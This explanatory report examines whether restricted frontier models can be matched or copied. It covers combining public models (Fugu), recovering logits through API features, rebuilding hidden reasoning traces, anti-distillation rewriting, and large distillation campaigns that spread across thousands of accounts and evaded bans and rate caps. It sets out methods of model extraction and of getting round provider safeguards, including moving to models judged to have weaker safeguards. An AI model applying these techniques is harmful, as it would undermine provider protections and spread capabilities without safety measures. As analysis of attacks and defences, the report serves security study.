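| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 88.4 | +2.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 84.2 | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 94.3 | +1.2 |
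| Humanity's Last Exam (many disciplines) | 50.0 | 49.8 | +0.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.3 | −1.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 94.8 | −1.2 |

The average gain over the best of the three models is about 1.5 points. The gains are largest in programming, where a system can often run its code and see what fails, and negligible on Humanity's Last Exam, which the models took without tools. This pattern is only a tendency, since SciCode doesn't fit it. Most of the other models' scores came from their own developers, whose test set-ups may have differed from Sakana AI's.

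According to *Fugu blends models task by task*, Fugu-Ultra scored higher than both restricted models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and CharXiv Reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench Pro, it led only the models then available. Build Fast with AI's *Fugu Ultra review* gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. If that is right, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was 11.1 points, and combining the models closed about two-fifths of it.

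Some of the ties are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. Fugu-Ultra's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond amounts to about two of the test's 198 questions, and several models score above 92%, which leaves a stronger model hardly any room to show its advantage.

The comparison also ignores cost. Fugu-Ultra could call several models for one request, and Sakana AI doesn't report how Opus 4.8 would have done with repeated attempts at the same total cost. In a more even test, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's final error averaged 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. Each system had only three runs, and scores varied between runs by more than that difference, so the test doesn't show that combining models helps.

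Early users were less impressed than the benchmarks suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes AI researcher Ethan Mollick, who found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow" and its results on his usual coding tests worse than Fable's. Others rated it highly for reviewing code, roughly level with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. These are a few people's impressions from the first days after release, but they concern open-ended work, where the system has less to check its work against.

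Sakana AI has since released an update, Fugu Ultra v1.1, which beat Fable 5 on most benchmarks without using it, according to the company's own figures in The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* reports that version 2.0 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them Sakana AI's own, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its pool. The eight benchmarks are mostly different from those in the June report, so they don't show whether the gap on SWE-Bench Pro has closed. The pool also changes, so if a combination catches up with a restricted model some months later, newer models in the pool may be as much the reason as the combining.

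The same page describes Fugu Cyber, a version for security work, the area closest to Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. It scored 86.9% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, a test of threat analysis. Sakana AI calls these results comparable to those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model. The company doesn't list the models in Fugu Cyber's pool or give their separate scores, so one specialised member might do nearly as well alone. Without that information, the results can't be taken as showing that available models add up to a restricted one, though they would otherwise be the strongest evidence yet. Systems with equal scores may also succeed on different tasks. Nobody has published a test of combined public models on only the flaws that Mythos Preview could find and that each public model could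 not find after many attempts.

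## Recovering hidden outputs from the outputs a provider shows

Combining finished answers only partly replaces a stronger model. Some customers can already use the strong model but want details the provider withholds, such as the probability of each possible token or the reasoning behind an answer. Whether a second account or a second view helps them depends on which detail they want.

### Why a few token scores can determine the rest

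Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If there are V tokens with scores z₁ to z_V, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V)).

A token that scores 1 point more than another is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The scores depend on one another. The model first condenses the text so far into an internal vector h, a list of d numbers. It then computes each token's score as a weighted sum of those d numbers, with a fixed set of weights for each token. If W is the table of all the weights, with V rows and d columns, the whole list of scores is

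z = Wh.

Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while d is usually a few thousand, so a list of 100,000 scores may have only a few thousand degrees of freedom. Every list the model can produce lies in one d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space, much as every point on a tabletop lies in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

Take a toy model with five tokens and an internal vector of two numbers, which for some text are 3 and 1.

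| Token | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 3 | 8.8% |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.2% |
| milk | (1, 1) | 4 | 23.9% |
| water | (2, −1) | 5 | 64.9% |
| juice | (1, −2) | 1 | 1.2% |

Suppose an observer knows the weights, and one account shows only tea's score while another shows only coffee's. Tea's score of 3 gives the first number in the internal vector but not the second, so milk could still have any score. Coffee's score of 1 gives the second number, and the observer can then calculate the other three scores: 3 + 1 = 4 for milk, 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for water, and 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 for juice.

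The second account has to show a score that depends differently on the internal vector. A token with weights (2, 0) would always score twice as much as tea, so seeing its score would add no information. Papoulis's determinant condition rules out the same kind of redundancy. Token scores, unlike a model's finished answers, are linear measurements of one underlying vector, so the comparison with phone sensors is close here.

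Providers usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores. Each log probability equals the token's score minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant can't be worked out from one log probability alone, because adding 10 to every score would also add 10 to the constant and leave the log probabilities unchanged. The observer in the toy example therefore has three unknowns and needs three log probabilities. For tea, coffee and milk, these are −2.43, −4.43 and −1.43. Milk's score is the sum of the other two, so adding the figures for tea and coffee and subtracting milk's cancels the scores and leaves −5.43, which is minus the constant. Adding 5.43 to each figure gives scores of 3, 1 and 4, and the scores for water and juice can be calculated as before.

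An outsider doesn't know the weights at first, but can use complete lists of scores for other texts instead. Suppose two such lists from the toy model are (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1, −2). Every other list the model produces is a combination of these two, so one that begins 3, 1 must be three times the first plus the second, or (3, 1, 4, 5, 1). In a real model, once the outsider has d independent lists, every further list is a combination of those, so counting the independent lists also reveals d.

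Pooling accounts can work because a model computes nearly the same scores for a given text regardless of who sends it. Each account can collect different entries from the same list of scores, much as STAG's two sensors collected different readings of one vibration. But rounding and small numerical differences between runs add errors, which matter more when there are thousands of unknowns to solve for.

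### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this structure in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they extracted the whole weight table of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed that their internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the exact size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal vector, but kept the figure private at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting that model's table would cost under $2,000.

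Ada's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so only about 2% of the scores in each list could vary independently. Someone with the table could in principle work out the other 98% from a well-chosen 2%.

They could recover the table only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible d × d matrix G, WG multiplied by G⁻¹h is Wh, so a model with weights WG and internal vector G⁻¹h produces the same scores as one with W and h, and no collection of scores can distinguish the two. More importantly, the table is only the last step of the calculation. The earlier layers, which turn a text into its internal vector and do nearly all the computation, stayed hidden. Someone with only the table would still have to query Ada to get its scores for a new text.

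The leak came from two features of the interface. One let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the other returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Either feature alone revealed little, but customers could combine them to recover much more of the model's list of token scores. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI addressed the cause by stopping customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned. The extraction cost only $20, so a rate limit would have delayed it without making it unaffordable.

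### Why providers show summaries of reasoning

A reasoning trace is much longer than an answer and shows how to reach it, which makes it good training material for another model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for withholding traces. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that a trace can contain information the model left out of its final answer. Part of Anthropic's concern is that companies that distil leading models have released the results without comparable safeguards, which makes harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity more likely (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

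Reasoning summaries let users follow roughly what the model did while giving a rival less to train on. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the typical summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is 592 tokens long, about a quarter of the length of the reasoning trace.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to the compromise because customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong. But O'Shei also describes an OpenAI experiment that supports the company's case. Student models trained on coding and defensive security work did better when they learned from exact traces than when they learned from summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting exact traces as a cybersecurity matter in particular.

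Extra accounts help much less with traces than with token scores. A model usually reasons differently each time it answers the same question, so summaries from two accounts describe different texts and cannot be interleaved as STAG's readings were. People have recovered some protected reasoning by using it across models or contexts, but O'Shei reports that the success rate of such attempts in OpenAI's own tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

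### Faithful copies and useful substitutes

A customer who can't get the original trace might try to write one that fits the visible answer. Suppose a model works out that 17 × 24 = 408, and its hidden trace splits the product into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, or 340 + 68. A customer who sees only the question and the answer might instead write 24 × 10 + 24 × 7, or 240 + 168. That reasoning is just as valid and could teach a student just as well, but it differs from the model's trace, and the customer can't tell from the answer which route the model took.

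A faithful copy of a hidden reasoning trace reproduces its text, or at least its actual steps. A useful substitute only has to lead correctly from question to answer in a way that a student model can learn from. The difference matters because providers hide traces for several reasons. A substitute won't reveal passwords, confidential instructions or personal details in the original trace, but a good one helps rivals copy the model's abilities as much as the original would.

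The limit that mutual information sets applies only to faithful copies, because whoever writes a substitute can fill the gaps with knowledge from elsewhere.

### Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries

Zhang and colleagues used models that show their reasoning to train a model that writes out a reasoning trace when given the question, the answer and, in some versions, a summary. They then applied it to the visible outputs of a model that hides its traces. They call this method Trace Inversion. The method resembles the Slepian–Wolf case in which someone can freely get a related string elsewhere.

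Zhang and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. They had trained the method on traces from a much weaker model. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the originals, and scored 52.8 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. A model with no special training, simply asked to write out the reasoning, scored 35.4. Some overlap is inevitable because two solutions to one problem share many numbers and common words. On pairs of adjacent tokens, which are harder to match by accident, the rebuilt traces scored only 29.7.

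The summary also added surprisingly little to the resemblance. Without it, the shared-token score was still 49.0, so most of the resemblance seems to come from the question, the answer and reasoning habits that models share. Zhang and colleagues think such scores understate the value of a summary, which can make the individual steps more coherent and correct.

Students trained on the rebuilt traces did perform well in some comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a test of science and mathematics problems, after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. It scored 19.7% after training on traces from the weak model used to train the rebuilder. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs evidently provided something the weak model couldn't, but that might have been better answers more than better reasoning, because the first training set included GPT-5.4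 mini's answers and the second included the weak model's.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training on rebuilt traces, and 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. The 36-point difference probably exaggerates how much Llama gained, because training on answers alone can make a model worse. Qwen's score on the same test fell from 71.2% to 61.0% when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

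Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, rebuild a model's reasoning from the question and final answer, without a summary of that reasoning. They first tried three published methods for extracting the hidden text of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and recovered nothing, even though the model had used 9,949 tokens in one case. They ran only one or two questions per method, through one kind of interface, so this doesn't rule out leaks elsewhere. Their own system produced structured explanations for Claude, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, which they call proxies for the hidden reasoning. They checked the system on a single MATH-500 problem and trained no student models, so there is hardly any evidence that it works.

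### Can a substitute teach better than the original?

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) writes reasoning that leads to the teacher's answer, using the style of the student's own model family and without trying to imitate the teacher's reasoning. Wang trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples each and tested them on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. GPT-6.1 Sol is an OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-Max is a stronger member of the student's family.

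| Source of reasoning | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published as Fable 5's own | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% |

When students were trained on the same Fable 5 answers, the one given TraceForge's reasoning scored higher on both tests than the one given the published reasoning. The lead on HumanEval+ is only six of 164 problems, and Wang trained each student once. The student given the published reasoning scored 66.5% on that test early in training, 33.5% later and 64.6% at the end, so a gap of under four percentage points is weak evidence. The lead on MBPP+ is more reliable because it appeared all five times Wang measured it.

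It is also unclear whether TraceForge beat Fable 5's real reasoning traces. Wang took Fable 5's reasoning from a public collection of coding sessions and treats it as the real trace. But Anthropic never returns raw traces, and Wang writes elsewhere in the paper that no provider does. If the collection contains summaries, the result shows that a generated trace can teach better than a summary, but not how it compares with the hidden original.

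The result for Trace Inversion is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' findings. The student model had reached 22.0% and 42.6% midway through training, then collapsed into loops and repetition. Wang found that the rebuilt traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it. Zhang and colleagues had also reported weaker results in coding than in other subjects. Still, Wang ran the competing method only once and offers TraceForge's output through a data service, so an independent repeat would be useful.

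In Wang's test of authenticity, an AI judge estimated how likely each trace was to have come from a Qwen model, so the test does not measure faithfulness to Fable 5. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66 and TraceForge's averaged 0.68, which rose to 0.82 when a second model picked the best of four. The forgeries' higher scores suggest that the judge was responding to typical features of Qwen's style.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tested faithfulness more directly. They trained one model to rebuild reasoning from the visible answers of four model families, by teaching it to prefer each family's real traces to synthetic alternatives. For each problem, they then rebuilt one trace from the target family's answer and another from a different family's answer, keeping only cases where both answers reached the same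 result. A judge chose which rebuilt trace was closer to the target's real one.

Counting ties as half, the trace rebuilt from the target's own answer won 57% to 65% of the judge's comparisons. It won 61% for MiMo, a model family that Shen and colleagues had kept out of the training. It would have won half if visible answers carried no sign of the reasoning behind them beyond the result. Answers therefore hold some clues to how the model reached them, but the clues look modest, and some may be matters of wording, because the judge also considered phrasing and notation.

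Shen and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.6 Luna, which hides its traces. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the rebuilt traces, scored 8.9 percentage points higher on school arithmetic and 6.4 points higher on competition mathematics than a student trained on the answers alone. Each result came from a single run. With teachers whose traces are visible, students often learned more from rebuilt traces than from the real ones. Shen and colleagues warn that a student's higher accuracy doesn't establish that anyone has recovered the teacher's reasoning. If anything, the better results from rebuilt traces are evidence that the student benefits from something other than how closely they match the originals.

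Researchers have offered two explanations for why a substitute might teach better. Zhang and colleagues point out that real traces contain false starts and dead ends, while rebuilt ones tend to go straight to the answer. Wang suspects that student models learn more easily from a familiar style, but Wang's comparisons can't separate style from the other differences between the methods. Both explanations could be right.

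### What happens when the student keeps training

Most of these studies test a student right after it finishes imitating the teacher. A serious rival would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to problems with checkable solutions and is trained to produce more of the kind that succeed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether summaries still protect a teacher after this further training.

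In one experiment, a weak model expanded summaries of a teacher model's reasoning into full-length traces. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on these traces initially did worse than one trained on the teacher's real traces. After reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap between them on two sets of harder mathematics problems, and both beat a student that had not first been trained on traces. The pattern was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

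The explanation depends on coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation raised coverage more than reinforcement learning did, but raised first-attempt accuracy less. The rebuilt reasoning only has to help the student occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent.

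This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, where exact traces kept their advantage even after some reinforcement learning, but several differences between the studies could explain it. Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries before training on them, and OpenAI may not have. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was also light, and its tasks were coding and security, while the other study used only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters. In mathematics, a short hint about the method can let a student work out the rest, which may be less true of a long debugging session. Javaheri and colleagues also based their comparison mainly on harder problems, which they think a copier is more likely to target. On an easier arithmetic test, students trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities than students trained on full traces did. Together, the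 results suggest that a copier working from summaries needs some extra computing and may end up with a weaker model, by an amount that depends on the subject.

### Rewriting traces so that they teach badly

A provider could show nearly all of a reasoning trace, instead of shortening it, in a form that people can follow but student models learn poorly from. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, PART, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it.

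The first change relies on how models learn from text. At each token, training adjusts the student in proportion to its surprise. If the student gave the actual next token a probability of p_y, and p₁ to p_V are its probabilities for all the tokens, the squared size of the adjustment to its scores is

Σpᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y.

With only two possible tokens, this comes to 0.02 when the student gave the right token a 90% chance and 1.62 when it gave it 10%. The surprising token therefore has nine times the influence, since √(1.62/0.02) is 9. Students keep giving "Hmm" and "Wait" low probabilities, so these words have a large influence on training, although Ding and colleagues regard them as nearly free of content. They may still have a function, because "Wait" often comes just before a model checks its work, and a student trained without it might learn to check less.

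The second change exploits the fact that a person can easily read a lemma before its proof, but a model that learns to write the lemma first has to produce it before working out the proof.

A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on the rewritten ones. That is a relative loss of 13.5%, or about two of the competition's 30 problems. The rewriting increased the teacher's computation by about 4%. Ding and colleagues found close matches in the rewritten traces for 91% of passages from the originals, compared with 18% in summaries. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

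Losing two problems would inconvenience a copier without stopping one, and the loss may not last. Ding and colleagues' student models learned only by imitation. Javaheri and colleagues tested a method other than PART for making a teacher's text less useful to students. Its effect almost vanished after reinforcement learning, unless the method was applied so heavily that it ruined the teacher's own answers. PART also keeps most of the original wording by design, so anyone who can put the steps back in order has something close to the original trace.

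Providers could withhold more, but the visible answer is often an explanation. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a copier wants the same steps. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that defences which treat each response separately probably can't prevent distillation, except in narrow areas such as cybersecurity where a provider can refuse to answer. They recommend looking for patterns across many related requests, which is difficult when a copier spreads those requests over many accounts.

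## Pooling thousands of accounts to copy a model

A company can copy a model by distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. It doesn't matter which account each output came from, so the company can split its questions among many accounts and put the answers in one file without fusing them. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this through thousands of colluding accounts, which look separate to the provider but serve one operator. The evidence that someone collected a great many answers is fairly strong, but it is much harder to tell how much those answers improved the copiers' models.

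### Why copying takes many different examples

A student model learns from each example roughly what the teacher model does in similar situations. A second answer to the same question usually adds little, so a copier mainly needs new questions, and enough of them to cover the range of the teacher's abilities.

Suppose programming consists of 10,000 equally common kinds of problem, and a copier's questions fall on them at random. After n questions, the expected share of kinds that have come up at least once is

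1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

If there are 10,000 equally common kinds of problem, randomly chosen questions will cover about 63% of them after 10,000 questions and 95% after 30,000. If the student model needs 100 examples of each kind, it needs a million questions even when they are spread perfectly evenly. Real problems aren't equally common, and the rare kinds take longest to collect.

An exchange is one request and its reply. An AI agent repairing a large program may need dozens of exchanges, one for each file it reads or command it runs. At 50 exchanges per task, a million tasks would take 50 million.

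Developers copying a model also use it for more than generating answers to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using US models to clean training data and to grade the new model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Grading also requires many queries, because the new model attempts each problem many times.

A narrow skill may need far fewer examples. The student models in Wang's TraceForge study each learned from 5,000 examples. One account sending one request a minute could collect that many in three and a half days, so volume limits protect a model's full range of abilities better than they protect any single ability.

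### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

Anthropic published its first figures in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes what the operators wanted. In September, Anthropic published a longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its own models, which Johnson (2026) covered in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

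| Accused company and period | Target | Accounts | Exchanges | What the operators sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | Claude | Not disclosed | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, reworded answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, disclosed February 2026 | Claude | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | Claude | Not disclosed | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
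| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June 2026 | Claude | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents' reasoning |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI, May–July 2026 | Claude, mainly Opus | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
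| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | Claude Opus | Not disclosed | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, coding sessions |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), 17 days in June and July 2026 | Claude Opus | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, data cleaning |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Claude | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its own users' sessions |
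| Moonshot AI in part, July 2026 | OpenAI's reasoning models | 15,000 suspicious users | 16,000 in two days | Hidden reasoning |

The five counts in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges. The June letter's 28.8 million overlap with these, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

The two Alibaba counts imply very different daily rates. The letter's figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, about 23 million of the later total would fall between 1 May and 5 June, leaving 128 million for the following 56 days, or 2.3 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic identified the campaign, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

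### Why a cap on each account hardly matters

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives surprisingly modest figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | About 670 | Dates not disclosed |
| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June | About 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | – | Up to 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days of cleaning reasoning traces | About 2,800 | 280 |
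| Xiaomi, 20 days | About 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of customers' requests | About 56 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 4 | 2 |

The first row is 16 million exchanges divided by about 24,000 accounts. The Zhipu row is accurate only if all 770,609 exchanges in its cleaning process went through the 273 accounts.

A limit of one request a minute would allow 1,440 a day, more than any of these averages. Current token limits also exceed average use. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 each. At the upper figure, 26 exchanges a day come to 650,000 tokens. A new customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier can now generate 400,000 output tokens a minute with Opus 5.5, so an account could produce a day's total in under two minutes,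 even if every token were output.

The averages understate how busy accounts were while active, because providers ban accounts during a campaign and operators open new ones. If a typical Alibaba account lasted only five of the 45 days, it sent about 230 requests a day during those five days. The February average of 670 exchanges per account also obscures large differences, since Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have sent at least 3,400 each. Even that many, spread over a few days, is ordinary use for a programmer with a coding agent.

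To see what a tighter cap would do, let E be the number of exchanges a copier wants, T the number of days and c the daily cap on each account. The copier then needs

accounts = E/(cT).

Making 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days takes 6,400 accounts if each is capped at 100 exchanges a day, and 64,000 if each is capped at 10. Alibaba's operators allegedly had 25,000. A cap of 10 would therefore have forced them to find about two and a half times as many accounts or take about two and a half times as long. Under the same cap, honest customers' agents would have used up their daily allowance within minutes.

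The main constraint is the cost of opening and replacing accounts. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of such accounts in a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). CNAS found that one reseller of model access lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, which suggests that bans are more a predictable expense than a deterrent.

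### Cloud platforms, resellers and other people's questions

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies mostly reach it through resellers, which open accounts elsewhere and forward their customers' requests. The resellers spread this traffic over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

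Splitting traffic this way hides its total as well as its purpose. A request to Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. CNAS says the model's developer may therefore see little or nothing of the request. Routing services that let programmers reach many companies' models through one connection create a similar problem because they can present their own credentials in place of the user's. The US agencies also say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

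Some of the accused companies apparently let their own customers supply the questions. Over ten days, Anthropic says, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, gave customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Anthropic says Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude without showing them the results. Customers bring a variety of problems that a research team would struggle to invent. They also bring private data, and one forwarded session contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

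A copier can even collect a model's outputs without any accounts of its own. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Limiting SenseTime's use could not have stopped this, even if Anthropic had linked any accounts SenseTime held, because the conversations came from many users of apps and routing services that had logged them.

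Copiers also move between models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to collect examples of hacking skill from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so it switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees choose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker. A safeguard on one model may therefore lead a copier to switch to another provider that offers much the same skill.

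### What the counts rest on

Nearly every figure above comes from the accuser's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic presents the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI has asked Congress for stronger export controls, according to 新智元.

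The counts could be too high or too low. Reseller networks carry ordinary customers' requests, so an account linked to a copier may also have sent requests that nobody used for training. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so it is unclear how many it could have trained on. But a developer that can't see traffic through cloud platforms will miss some campaigns entirely.

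Some disclosures give stronger evidence than others for naming particular companies. In February, Anthropic said it had matched network addresses, payment methods and details attached to requests. Some of these details corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had in some cases seen the same operators. OpenAI linked individuals working for Moonshot to a "core cluster" of the July activity. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this link, and the company declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected, so the 15,000 users may not all have served one operator.

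The accused companies had said little when these reports appeared. Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter, and Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment but had not yet received a response.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed accusations of distillation by Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

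The agencies may have evidence that the AI companies lack, but parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek can't have used either by mid-2025, let alone for the original R1, which it released in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, which the company updated during 2025, but the stated dates would still be wrong.

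### How much of a student's ability came from its teacher

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much a company collected, but it doesn't show how much the company's model improved as a result.

The February figures don't show large-scale distillation by DeepSeek. It accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns, which at the average length comes to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good solutions. CNAS argues that even a third of the three campaigns' tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by "orders of magnitude", but a third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133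 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. The July campaign was about 80 times larger than DeepSeek's February one, so DeepSeek may depend on distillation much more now than the February evidence could establish.

Comparing the finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped either, because outsiders see only the final scores, not what the student would have scored without the teacher. Suppose a teacher scores 85 on a test and its alleged student scores 80. If the student would have scored 50 on its own, distillation closed 30 of the 35 points between them, but if it would have scored 78, distillation closed only 2 of 7.

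CNAS acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much distillation contributes. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders don't have the starting model or either dataset, and a run of realistic size costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing strengths and weaknesses is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but this could equally be because programming skill is easier to distil or because companies with limited computing power concentrate on what customers pay for.

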